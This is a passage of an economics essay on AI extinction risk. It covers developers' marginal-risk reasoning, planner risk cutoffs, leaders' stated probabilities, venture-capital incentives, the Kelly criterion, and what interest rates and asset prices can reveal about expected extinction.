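In one of Grace's examples, a person chooses between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human one for $10,000. They believe that hiring AI systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, and they care about that, but their own choice adds very little to it. Suppose a billion people face this choice, and each would pay $1 million to prevent the eventual loss of power. If each person who hires the AI contributes a billionth of the problem, they harm themselves by a tenth of a cent and save $9,900. They all hire the AI, and each saves $9,900 but suffers a loss they would have paid $1 million to avoid.

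In Grace's other example, a person deploys a large model because calling it off would hurt their career. Fewer people take part in this case, and each contributes more. The relevant quantity is the risk the developer adds. Suppose the system carries a 10% risk of extinction no matter who builds it.

| If the developer holds back | Risk if they hold back | Risk they add by going ahead |
|---|---|---|
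| Nobody else builds it | 0% | 10% |
| A rival builds it with 90% probability | 9% | 1% |
| A rival certainly builds it a year later, when it is a tenth safer | 9% | 1% |
| Their example lowers the rival's probability to 50% | 5% | 5% |
| A rival builds a second system with 90% probability, whatever they do | 9% | 9.1% |

A developer who would refuse to add more than 2% risk should go ahead in the second and third cases and hold back in the others. The excuse works only if the developer's system would replace the rival's. It is weakest in the last case, because two dangerous systems carry nearly twice the risk of one.

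The reasoning can be correct for each developer and still be disastrous for all of them. If five companies are each sure that another would build the system, each calculates that it adds nothing to the risk, yet together they create a 10% risk. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the same reasoning by an individual researcher at OpenAI, who may think that OpenAI would go ahead without them and that Google would go ahead without OpenAI.

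A developer may excuse the risk it takes by arguing that a rival would take it anyway. The same argument applies to the benefits, such as longer life. If the developer expects a rival to deliver them anyway, it gains mostly the private payoff by going first.

Events in September 2026 suggest that rivals do respond to each other. According to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman then said that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) adds that Altman promised to match Anthropic's first commitment, and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's position. Promises are easy to make, and Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping. Still, a developer who heard those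 statements had less reason to treat a rival's decision as fixed.

Governments can make the same excuse. When asked about extinction that month, President Trump said he was more concerned about what would happen if the United States did not win at AI.

Some safety policies now use a version of this reasoning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many AI organisations increasingly judge a system by its marginal risk, the difference in risk compared with a baseline, and that they choose different baselines. If the baseline were the systems already on the market, each release would raise it for the next. Ten releases that each added half a percentage point of risk would add five points in total, though none looked dangerous on its own.

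### What a planner would accept and pay

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept on everyone's behalf. With γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and AI-driven growth of 30% a year, the planner should develop the technology only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. With logarithmic utility, the cutoff is 45%, and with γ = 2 it is about 0.001%.

These cutoffs fall much faster than Jones's as γ rises, mainly because the two models value life differently. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a bare minimum of consumption, and their results are consistent with a world that now consumes about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with 6 times in Jones's calibration. If a year of life were worth 6 times a year's consumption, the same planner would accept a risk of about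 16%. So 0.28% is a poor guide to the risk society should accept, unless people value their lives far more than their behaviour suggests.

The estimates of how much the planner would give up for safety use logarithmic utility, where this problem is much smaller. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of everyone's consumption forever. With consumption growing by 30% a year, that loss sets people back by only about seven years. For a 1% immediate risk plus a 1% risk of extinction 50 years later, the planner would still give up about a quarter of consumption.

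These figures suggest that actual spending has been far too low, though they are not a budget, since nobody can buy certain safety at any price. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely grown since, but it would have to be thousands of times larger to reach even 1% of world consumption.

### The risks that people say they would take

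Scott Aaronson is unusual in having named a cutoff for acceptable risk. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a blog post from March 2023, he puts his "Faust parameter" at perhaps 2%. This is the highest probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. After some readers mistook the figure for his estimate of the actual risk, he gave a separate estimate, also about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

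He hopes to gain knowledge, which everyone could share but which a scientist probably values more than most people do. So his cutoff for acceptable risk may be higher than the public's, even though he doesn't run an AI company.

AI leaders have mostly stated how likely they think a catastrophe is. The table combines figures from Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) with one from SmarterArticles and one from the supplement.

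| Person | Stated probability | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | 2011 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | 2023 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | AI catastrophe | August 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills everyone within ten years | September 2026 |
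| Elon Musk | About 20% | AI catastrophe | Reported September 2026 |

Hinton calls estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe wild guesses based on gut feeling. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

A leader who puts the danger from AI at 20% and keeps building it does not necessarily have a cutoff for acceptable risk above 20%. The estimate covers everyone's AI, and the leader's own decision may change the danger only slightly. A leader who thinks the risk would be 25% without their company and 20% with it believes the company reduces the risk, and could carry on even with a cutoff of zero. This belief is convenient for anyone who wants to build AI, and competing leaders cannot all be right about it.

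Polls show that many Americans would prefer less risk, although pollsters mostly ask how fast AI should be developed, not how high a probability of disaster people would accept. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September 2026 found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI someday destroying humanity. According to SmarterArticles, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. So at least 15% saw a moderate or greater risk but did not support a pause.

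The poll question closest to a trade-off was about competition between countries. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that 43% of respondents would accept the United States falling behind if that made AI safer, while 37% would take the risk to stay ahead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

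A person's use of AI is very weak evidence of how much risk they would choose for everyone. In a 2025 survey, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Someone who holds both views may keep using a chatbot because stopping would give up all its benefits and reduce the danger by practically nothing.

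### How little strangers would have to count

The argument about AI leaders requires that harm to others count for little or nothing in their choice. Because there are eight billion other people, the weight given to each must be extremely small. If a developer values a stranger's life at a millionth of their own, the deaths of all eight billion still weigh 8,000 times as much as the developer's own death.

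Suppose winning would make the developer's life twice as good, so their selfish cutoff is 50%. The table shows how the cutoff changes with the weight they give each stranger, both when success does nothing for strangers and when it makes strangers' lives 10% better.

| Weight on a stranger's life | Strangers gain nothing | Strangers' lives improve by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 50% |
| One ten-billionth | 36% | 38% |
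| One billionth | 10% | 17% |
| One hundred-millionth | 1.2% | 10% |
| One millionth | 0.012% | 9.1% |

If strangers gain nothing, even a tiny amount of concern for them makes the gamble unacceptable. If they gain too, more concern moves the developer's cutoff closer to the 9.1% they would choose for themselves. Population size cancels out again, so a developer who cares at all in this way has nearly the same cutoff as society. A developer who accepts a 10% or 20% risk may therefore care about strangers a great deal and expect AI to do them a lot of good.

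The calculation also assumes that concern grows in proportion to the number of people, but for most of us it does not. The supplement describes people who discuss human extinction calmly but would be horrified by a single child's cancer. Grace notes that people rarely give large amounts of money to poorer people who would benefit more from it. If the developer in the table cared nine times as much about the rest of humanity, whatever its size, as about their own life, their cutoff would be 9.1% even if strangers gained nothing.

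Limited concern of this kind is not irrational in the sense used here, but it has odd consequences. If each stranger's life counts for a millionth of the developer's, and their combined weight is capped at nine times that of the developer's life, the developer reaches the limit at nine million deaths and is indifferent to the remaining 7.99 billion. Few people would defend that attitude once someone pointed it out to them. Someone might still plausibly feel this way while deciding, and the argument about AI leaders depends only on that.

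### Consent

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Like Häggström's objection about consent, his complaint would still apply if the gamble were a good one.

The acceptable risk also differs from person to person. In exchange for unlimited consumption, an average American with γ = 2 should accept a risk of up to 14%, and one with γ = 3 only 7.7%. A launch with a 10% risk would therefore be a good bet for the first person but a bad one for the second, who cannot opt out and could not be compensated if it failed. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or chief executives to make this decision for everyone. They think these people are exceptionally willing to take existential risks, and call this a dictatorial way of combining preferences.

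Requiring everyone's agreement would not work either, because it would give a veto to anyone who refused all risk. Waiting also harms people who never agreed to it, such as a dying patient whom the technology might have saved.

Societies usually deal with this by setting public limits on the risks that some people may impose on others. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in ten years is over 1% a year, or about 100 times the upper limit. AI developers mostly have no comparable limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that developers set thresholds for what a model can do, and crossing one triggers specific safeguards. These thresholds are easier to test than a probability of extinction, but the public cannot tell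 from them how much risk it faces.

Some researchers have proposed consulting the public or panels of affected groups about how much risk is acceptable. Taking the decision out of the companies' hands has wide support. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans want independent safety standards for AI companies. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. But Americans are only about 4% of the people who would die in a human extinction, and the rest have no vote on the bill or on whether companies take the risk.

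## Venture capital and risks that cannot be diversified

Much of the money for AI comes from investors who expect most of their bets to fail. Venture capitalists buy stakes in young companies, mostly with money from pension funds, universities and other institutions. They may want a company to take far more risk than its founder would, because they own pieces of many companies and a few successes can pay for all the failures. Taking more risk for this reason makes sense with ordinary business risks, but not with a risk of extinction.

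### A few investments return most of the money

Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. Each company independently has a 2% chance of returning 100 times the stake, and otherwise returns nothing. On average the fund doubles its money. It has a 13% chance of losing everything, a 27% chance of breaking even with exactly one success, and a 60% chance of making a profit. Someone who made only one of these investments would have a 98% chance of losing everything, while a fund that made 1,000 would have less than a 1% chance of losing money.

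Because of limited liability, the fund loses $1 million on a failed company whether or not the company harmed thousands of people before closing. The fund would rather own these companies than 100 safe ones, each certain to return 1.5 times the stake.

The 2% chance is realistic. Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) put the success rate of early-stage venture investments at about 1.9–2% in *Beyond Picking Winners*. The rate in their own data on 9,255 deals is higher, at about 9%, which they attribute to successful companies being easier to observe. A hundredfold return is much rarer than the example implies. The investment platform AngelList examined 1,808 early investments up to June 2019, and the best returned more than 100 times the stake.

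Other data show the same pattern less starkly. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examines American startups that first received venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the money returned. *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (Kyle Stanford, 2025) reports that around 80% of investments return no more than the amount invested and fewer than 5% return at least 20 times that amount.

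AngelList found that the profitable investments roughly follow a power law, in which the share of investments that return at least x times the stake is proportional to x^−1.3. A return ten times as large is about 20 times as rare, a decline slow enough for the largest winners to dominate the total. If the exponent were −1, the average return would be infinite.

Investors can hardly tell in advance which companies will win. Kerr and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.1 between the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave companies when first investing and the eventual returns. An investor who cannot pick winners needs to own many companies to have a good chance of owning a winner. In AngelList's simulations, an equal stake in every company did better after fees than 74% of ten-company portfolios.

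The legal scholars Broughman and Wansley (2023) point out in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that fund managers have a further reason to like extreme outcomes. Managers usually receive a share of the fund's profits but do not have to pay back a share of its losses. With a 20% share, the manager in the example would earn $22.7 million on average, compared with $20 million if the fund were certain to double its money.

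If the companies all succeeded or failed together, the fund would still double its money on average, but it would lose everything 98% of the time, and the manager's average share would rise to $39.6 million. Real investments are partly correlated, because companies in the same industry face the same shocks. Liang and colleagues found that this correlation barely changes the average number of successes but makes extreme results more likely.

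Venture funds now depend heavily on AI. Fortune (2026) reported in July that 86% of the money American venture capitalists had invested that year went to AI deals. A fund with stakes in 50 AI companies may therefore be much less diversified than it looks.

### The founder owns one company

A founder usually has most of their wealth and many years of work in a single company. Suppose a founder has $1 million in savings and a 2% chance of making $200 million. The average gain is $4 million, and an investor with hundreds of similar stakes could value each at nearly that much. The founder would value this chance the same as a sure $112,000 with logarithmic utility, or about $20,000 with γ = 2.

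*The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) found that, over about 20 years, founders of venture-backed companies received an average of $5.8 million when their company was sold or went public. But almost three-quarters received nothing, and a few received more than a billion dollars. Given the low salaries that founders accept, a founder with risk aversion γ = 2 should value the whole prospect only slightly above an ordinary job.

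Many people start companies anyway. In an earlier version of the study, Hall and Woodward concluded that startups attract people who are less averse to risk, have more savings, like running a company, or are optimistic about their product. If they are right, the typical founder is bolder than most people before any investor gets involved, though some of that boldness may come from overestimating the chance of success.

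### How investors pass their taste for risk to founders

The older theory of venture capital holds that investors watch founders closely and restrain them. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors more often have to persuade cautious founders to gamble. Investors usually buy preferred stock, which helps them do this. They can take back the money they put in before the founder receives anything, or convert the stock into ordinary shares if the company does well.

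Suppose investors paid $50 million for half of a company, and the founder owns the other half. A buyer offers $60 million for the whole company. The alternative is an expansion with a 10% chance of making the company worth $1.5 billion and a 90% chance of making it worthless. The investors prefer the expansion because their half would be worth $75 million on average. The table shows what a founder with logarithmic utility would prefer.

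| Founder's savings | Investors' shares | Founder's wealth after selling | Sure sum as good as expanding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Ordinary | $31 million | $1.9 million | Sell |
| $1 million | Preferred | $11 million | $1.9 million | Sell |
| $40 million | Ordinary | $70 million | $54 million | Sell |
| $40 million | Preferred | $50 million | $54 million | Expand |

Preferred stock makes a modest sale less attractive to the founder, but that is not enough to make a founder with few savings pursue a risky strategy. Broughman and Wansley think this is why investors increasingly let founders sell some of their shares early. Investors may also promise to keep a founder in charge when the company struggles, and to help them find a new job if it fails. In return, the founder pursues the risky strategy.

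Investors can also apply pressure more directly. They typically provide enough money for only 12 to 24 months, so a founder who grows too slowly may not get more. They often sit on the board, and some can veto a sale below a certain price, which would force the founder in the example to expand.

Broughman and Wansley argue that this arrangement leads companies to hire people without vetting them, release unfinished products, or sell something illegal in the hope that the law will change. Customers and the public bear part of the risk without being paid for it. Their evidence is mostly a formal model and examples like these. Founders have also gained more control of their companies in recent decades, perhaps partly because investors now compete harder for the best startups.

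The theory only partly fits AI companies. Anthropic's founders control most of the votes, so investors cannot order them to take a risk. But developing advanced AI costs so much that even a founder with full control has to keep investors interested. Investors would also die in an extinction, so they have no more reason than the founder to want one. They could still increase the risk by rewarding speed, especially if they think the danger is remote.

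### When one failure ends everything

Suppose that 100 AI projects each have an independent 1% chance of causing human extinction. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The venture fund would double its investors' money with only two successes out of 100, but if even one of the AI projects caused extinction, the profits from the other 99 would be worthless because everyone would be dead.

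An investor faces this risk whether they own shares in all 100 projects or in none, because the risk depends on how many projects go ahead, not on who owns them.

Shared weaknesses make a venture fund riskier, but they reduce the total risk to humanity from dangerous projects. If the 100 projects shared a design that had a 1% chance of being lethal in every case and was otherwise always safe, the total risk would be 1%, instead of the 63% for independent projects.

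An undiversifiable risk is one that hits every holding at once, so that spreading investments does not reduce it. Most investments carry some risk of this kind and some that spreading can remove. Suppose an investor divides their money equally among n shares, each with a yearly standard deviation of σ, and any two of the shares have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the whole portfolio is

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρσ²

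As n grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρσ², the variance that diversification cannot remove. If σ is 50% and ρ is 0.3, the standard deviation is 50% for one share and about 28% for a portfolio of a hundred. Adding more shares can never bring it below about 27%.

Someone who owns only shares cannot diversify away the risk of a stock market crash, but they can hold some of their money in cash or government bonds instead. They can also pay someone else to take on the risk, or bet that prices will fall. After a crash, people still own the companies, and those with cash can buy shares cheaply. Extinction would leave no buyers and no safe holdings, so nobody would pay anything today for a security that pays out only after extinction.

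Venture investors also limit their losses by testing an idea before funding it in full. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The investor can drop the project after a bad result. After a good one, the project is worth $890 on average, net of its cost, and a 10% chance of that makes the test worth up to $89.

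Testing an AI system is valuable for the same reason if the test reveals the danger while the developer can still stop. Releasing the system to find out what happens is different, because after a bad result there may be nobody left to stop the project.

### Double or nothing with the whole world

Some people would accept a high risk of extinction even after taking all this into account. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen described an imaginary bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The bet had a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*).

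Bankman-Fried accepted the bet, provided that the second Earth doubled the value of the first. It might not do so if people from our Earth would eventually have settled the other planet anyway. He had just said he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, meaning that two Earths are twice as good as one. On this view, the bet has an expected value of 1.02 Earths, slightly more than the one we have.

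Cowen then asked what would happen if Bankman-Fried kept playing. After ten rounds, there is a 0.12% chance of having 1,024 Earths and a 99.88% chance of having none, for an average of 1.22 Earths. Another round always raises the average, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop. But a player who never stops is certain to destroy everything eventually. When Cowen suggested that this would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

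FTX collapsed later that year and a jury eventually convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, but neither event shows whether he was right about the bet. His answer also gives little support to the argument about AI leaders, because it depends on valuing other people's lives as much as one's own, and a selfish person gains nothing from a second Earth full of strangers.

Risk-neutral people may still be unusually common among the very successful. If 1,000 people each bet everything they own five times in a row, with a 60% chance of doubling it each time, about 78 of them will end up with 32 times their original wealth and the rest will have nothing. Someone who bet a fifth of their wealth each time and won all five bets would have only about 2.5 times their original wealth. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bankman-Fried said that people who think about how to help the world will probably be over-represented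 among the most successful, and perhaps also among the least. The people who reach the top of a risky industry may therefore be those most willing to bet everything again.

### The Kelly criterion

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much of their money a gambler should stake if they want it to grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a bet wins with probability p and pays b for each unit staked. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of their wealth each time, its long-run growth rate per bet is

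p × log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

This is highest when

f = p − (1 − p)/b

For a coin that wins 60% of the time and pays even money, f is 20%. The table shows the results for someone who starts with 1 and makes 100 such bets. Half of all players end up with the median or more.

| Share of wealth staked each time | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
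| 20% | 50 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

Staking more always raises the average, but going above 20% lowers the median. For people who stake everything, the average comes entirely from a less than one-in-a-sextillion chance of winning every time. Kelly's formula gives a stake of about 1% of one's wealth for each of the venture investments in the first example, and 2% for a 51% chance of doubling one's money. But in Cowen's bet the player must stake the whole world each time.

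Scott Alexander applied this idea to technology in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), a blog post responding to Aaronson's case for going ahead with AI. Alexander imagines ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well. Some people would die in accidents, but everyone else would probably live in safety and abundance. Ten technologies like AI with the same odds would have a one-in-1,024 chance of producing unimaginable abundance, and would otherwise kill everyone. He concludes that society can be bold about most technologies but should be much more careful with those that put everything at stake.

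The distinction is sound, but the conclusion depends a lot on the odds. If ten technologies each carried a 2% risk of extinction, the highest that Aaronson said he might accept, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving all ten. Its overall chance of survival might be higher if some of the technologies protected it from other dangers. And there would be no long series of bets if one successful launch of advanced AI permanently removed the need for more.

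Taken literally, Kelly's rule is also too strict to be useful for setting a risk cutoff. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the rule forbids any bet that could lose everything, even if the chance of that is one in a trillion. Jones's model also uses logarithmic utility but treats death as a finite loss, which is why a total extinction risk of about one in three could be acceptable under it.

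A more basic objection is that not everyone wants the fastest long-run growth. The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that Kelly's rule is best only for people with logarithmic utility. A gambler who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than one who consistently stakes more. But someone who cares only about average wealth would prefer a tiny chance of an enormous fortune, and Kelly's mathematics does not prove that preference mistaken.

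Bankman-Fried's position is therefore consistent, even though continuing to play almost guarantees disaster. A person can reject it by denying that a thousand Earths are a thousand times as good as one, or by caring separately about whether humanity survives. Neither reason requires Kelly's rule. A selfish founder with bounded utility has a simpler reason to stop, because further wins soon add almost nothing to their life.

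### Owners of the whole market

Some large funds own a small part of nearly every listed company. If an AI company damages other companies, the value of these funds' holdings falls, so the funds have a reason, which founders and venture investors lack, to restrain AI companies.

Suppose all companies together are worth $100 trillion, including an AI developer worth $2 trillion. A new system would add $500 billion to the developer's value if it worked. The table shows the highest risk of failure an investor would accept if they cared only about the average value of their shares.

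| What failure destroys | Owner of the developer alone | Owner of the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 20% | 20% |
| The developer and $20 trillion of other companies' value | 20% | 2.2% |
| Every company, but nobody dies | 20% | 0.5% |
| Every company and everyone alive | 20% | 0.5% |

An investor who owns the whole market is much more cautious about a disaster that damages other companies. But the last two rows are the same, because an investor cannot lose more than everything they own, even if humanity goes extinct. If the calculation also counted eight billion lives at $1 million each, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would fall to about 0.006%.

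The owner of the whole market also shares in AI's benefits to other companies. If the system would add another $10 trillion to their value, the owner would accept a risk of up to 9.5%. Share indexes already depend heavily on a few technology companies. Kyle Stanford reports that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, made up 39.7% of its value in November 2025, partly because of AI. A fund that tracks the index could lose a lot of money if AI development slowed.

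These funds have a clearer reason to oppose a race between developers. If two companies are competing for the same $500 billion prize, a fund that owns equal shares of both gains nothing when one beats the other. It should prefer that both slow down, as long as the danger avoided outweighs the losses from delay.

Acting on that preference would be difficult. A fund cannot vote on a private company's decisions unless it owns shares, and its votes count for little if the founders hold a majority. A fund that paid for a campaign to make AI safer would bear the whole cost, while its competitors' clients would get most of the benefit.

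A pension fund that considered only its investments would rate a disaster that bankrupted every company and one that also killed all its pensioners as equally bad. To treat extinction as worse, it would have to consider its clients' lives as well as their money.

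## What financial markets can and cannot say about extinction

People often use market prices to estimate probabilities. If a contract that pays $1 when a candidate wins an election costs 60 cents, traders probably give the candidate about a 60% chance. This method works poorly for finding out how likely investors think it is that AI will kill everyone, because no one who bet on extinction would be alive to collect.

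### A bet that nobody can collect

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity will be extinct within ten years, and everyone else thinks the chance is close to zero. A contract that pays $1 in the event of extinction is worthless to all of them, because none of them would be alive to spend the money. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives is a bond, and its price depends on both the chance of extinction and how much people want to have money in ten years. Traders in an election market can compare the contracts on the two candidates, but here the extinction contract is always worthless, so they have nothing to compare the bond with and cannot separate the two influences on its price.

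A trader who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years can try to profit in advance by borrowing. If they borrow $1,000 for ten years at 3% interest, they will owe $1,344, but because they think there is a 10% chance they will never have to repay it, the loan is like borrowing at 1.9% to them. They benefit only if they spend the money before extinction. Traders who are right about ordinary events help to correct prices because their profits let them place bigger bets next time. This can't happen with extinction, because the traders who predicted it die with everyone else.

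### Why extinction drops out of relative prices

Economists price assets with a stochastic discount factor, M, which is the value investors place today on one unit of consumption in a given future state. M is high for states in which people will be poor and low for states in which they will be rich. A claim that pays Y on a certain date is worth

V(Y) = E[M × Y]

where E stands for the expected value. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that M should be zero after extinction, presuming that investors do not value payments that arrive when there are no humans. If q is the chance of extinction before the payment date, the formula becomes

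V(Y) = (1 − q) × E[M × Y | survival]

where the average now covers only the states with survivors. The factor 1 − q is the same for every claim that pays on that date, so it cancels when we divide one price by another:

V(Y₁) / V(Y₂) = E[M × Y₁ | survival] / E[M × Y₂ | survival]

Suppose an AI developer and a grocery chain are each worth 100 today, and each will make a single payment to shareholders in ten years. The developer can release a system that would raise its own payment by 5% if humanity survives. The table shows what each company is worth after the release.

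| Risk of extinction from the release | Developer | Grocery chain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 105 | 100 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 104 | 99 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 94.5 | 90 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 50 | 1.05 |

The danger costs both companies' shareholders the same percentage, although the grocery chain did nothing to cause it. If the developer's executives earned a bonus for outperforming other companies, they would receive it at every level of risk in the table. Investors might move their money from the developer to the chain if the danger were bankruptcy, but they have no reason to do so here, because both companies' shares would be useless after extinction.

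The developer's own share price falls below 100 once the risk exceeds about 4.8%, so its shareholders have some reason to object. But the price falls only if investors believe the risk is real.

Extinction risk cancels out of relative prices only for payments due on the same date. If the risk is 2% every year, a payment due in five years loses about 10% of its value and one due in 30 years loses about 45%. Shares in an AI developer whose profits lie far in the future would fall further than shares in a grocer that pays dividends now, but so would shares in a young drug company with no connection to AI. A reckless developer can also lose value relative to other companies if investors expect lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, since these would cost its shareholders money if humanity survives.

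### Interest rates as a warning sign

Extinction risk makes every future payment worth less relative to money today, so it should affect the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation).

Suppose a person who consumes c saves one more unit for a year at a real rate r. This costs them u′(c) now. If they are still alive in a year, they receive 1 + r, by which time their consumption has grown by g. Let δ be the yearly risk of extinction and ρ the rate at which they discount the future out of simple impatience. They have no reason to save more or less when

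u′(c) = (1 − δ) × (1 + r) × u′(c × (1 + g)) / (1 + ρ)

In Jones's utility function, u′(c) is c^(−γ), which gives

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ / (1 − δ)

and, when the numbers are small,

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

People save less if they expect to die soon or become rich, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. The table applies the approximate formula with ρ = 1%.

| What people expect | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
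|---|---|---|
| 1% growth, no extinction risk | 2% | 3% |
| 1% growth, 2% yearly extinction risk | 4% | 5% |
| 3% growth, no extinction risk | 4% | 7% |
| 30% growth, no extinction risk | 31% | 61% |

If γ is 1, a real interest rate of 4% could mean that people expect either a 2% yearly risk of extinction or 3% economic growth. We cannot tell which from the rate alone.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used this reasoning to judge how soon investors expect advanced AI. Real interest rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low, but they would have been high if investors expected either extinction or explosive growth in that time. They concluded that either such AI was unlikely to arrive within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

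Rates have risen since then. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (31 March 2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%. He said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms, and nothing like what one would see if investors expected 30% growth. He treats interest rates as a rough check that can rule out such extreme growth in the near future, but doesn't think they could easily be used to tell whether investors expect growth of 5% instead of 2% or 3%.

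Interest rates are much weaker evidence about extinction risk, because many people who worry about AI expect a single dangerous period, not a risk that recurs every year. If the chance of extinction before a bond matures in T years is q, it adds about −log(1 − q)/T to the bond's yearly yield. For a 30-year bond, a 1% risk adds 0.03 percentage points, and yields often move more than that in a day. A 10% risk adds 0.35 points, and a 25% risk adds about 1 point. Even if every investor accepted Dario Amodei's 10–25% estimate for a civilisation-scale catastrophe and took it to mean extinction, the 30-year rate would be at most about a point higher than if they saw no danger.

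We also cannot tell how much of the 2.75% reflects fear of extinction. With γ = 1 and expected growth of 1%, the formula accounts for 2 percentage points and leaves 0.75 points for extinction, which would imply about a 20% chance of extinction over 30 years. If people instead expect growth of 1.75%, the formula accounts for the full 2.75%.

### The evidence on growth and interest rates

The growth part of the formula has some support. Chow and colleagues' *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) compares real interest rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with each economy's growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth. Because the periods overlap, there are far fewer independent observations than points on the graphs.

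Much of the difficulty is in measuring real interest rates. Most bonds pay a fixed sum of money, so researchers must subtract expected inflation, which many have estimated from past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have put expected US inflation at about 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%, a difference large enough to hide a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, along with forecasts of inflation and growth for 89 countries, and subtracted an estimate of each government's default risk. Real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth, and the two tended to change together.

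Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version of the study finds the same positive relationship across countries, for both expected and actual growth. Earlier researchers, who mostly used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative relationship. At short horizons, rates can also affect growth, because a central bank that sets rates too high slows the economy.

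None of this tests the formula at growth rates near 30%. It also cannot test the extinction part directly, because no country's population has ever clearly expected human extinction.

### Why the warning might fail

An investor who sees the danger of extinction before others may be unable to profit from it. They could borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and hope to buy them back more cheaply after interest rates rise. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75% to 4.75%, a bond with a single payment in 30 years would lose 44% of its value. But the investor profits only if others become worried while there is still time to spend the money. Anyone can act on the same belief by saving less, but this has little effect on interest rates if only a few people do it.

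Someone who fears an AI disaster may also save more, in case it leaves them alive but poor. The risk of extinction alone gives them little reason to do this. Suppose there is a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption, and that safe bonds still pay afterwards. With γ = 2, a dollar would be worth four times as much after the disaster, so demand for bonds would lower the interest rate by about 6 percentage points. A 0.7% yearly chance of this disaster would be enough to cancel the effect of a 2% yearly risk of extinction on the interest rate.

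Ordinary uncertainty about growth works in the same direction. If the standard deviation of yearly growth is s, the formula for the interest rate gains another term:

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²s²

With γ = 2, a standard deviation of 10% lowers the rate by 2 points, which is enough to hide the same extinction risk.

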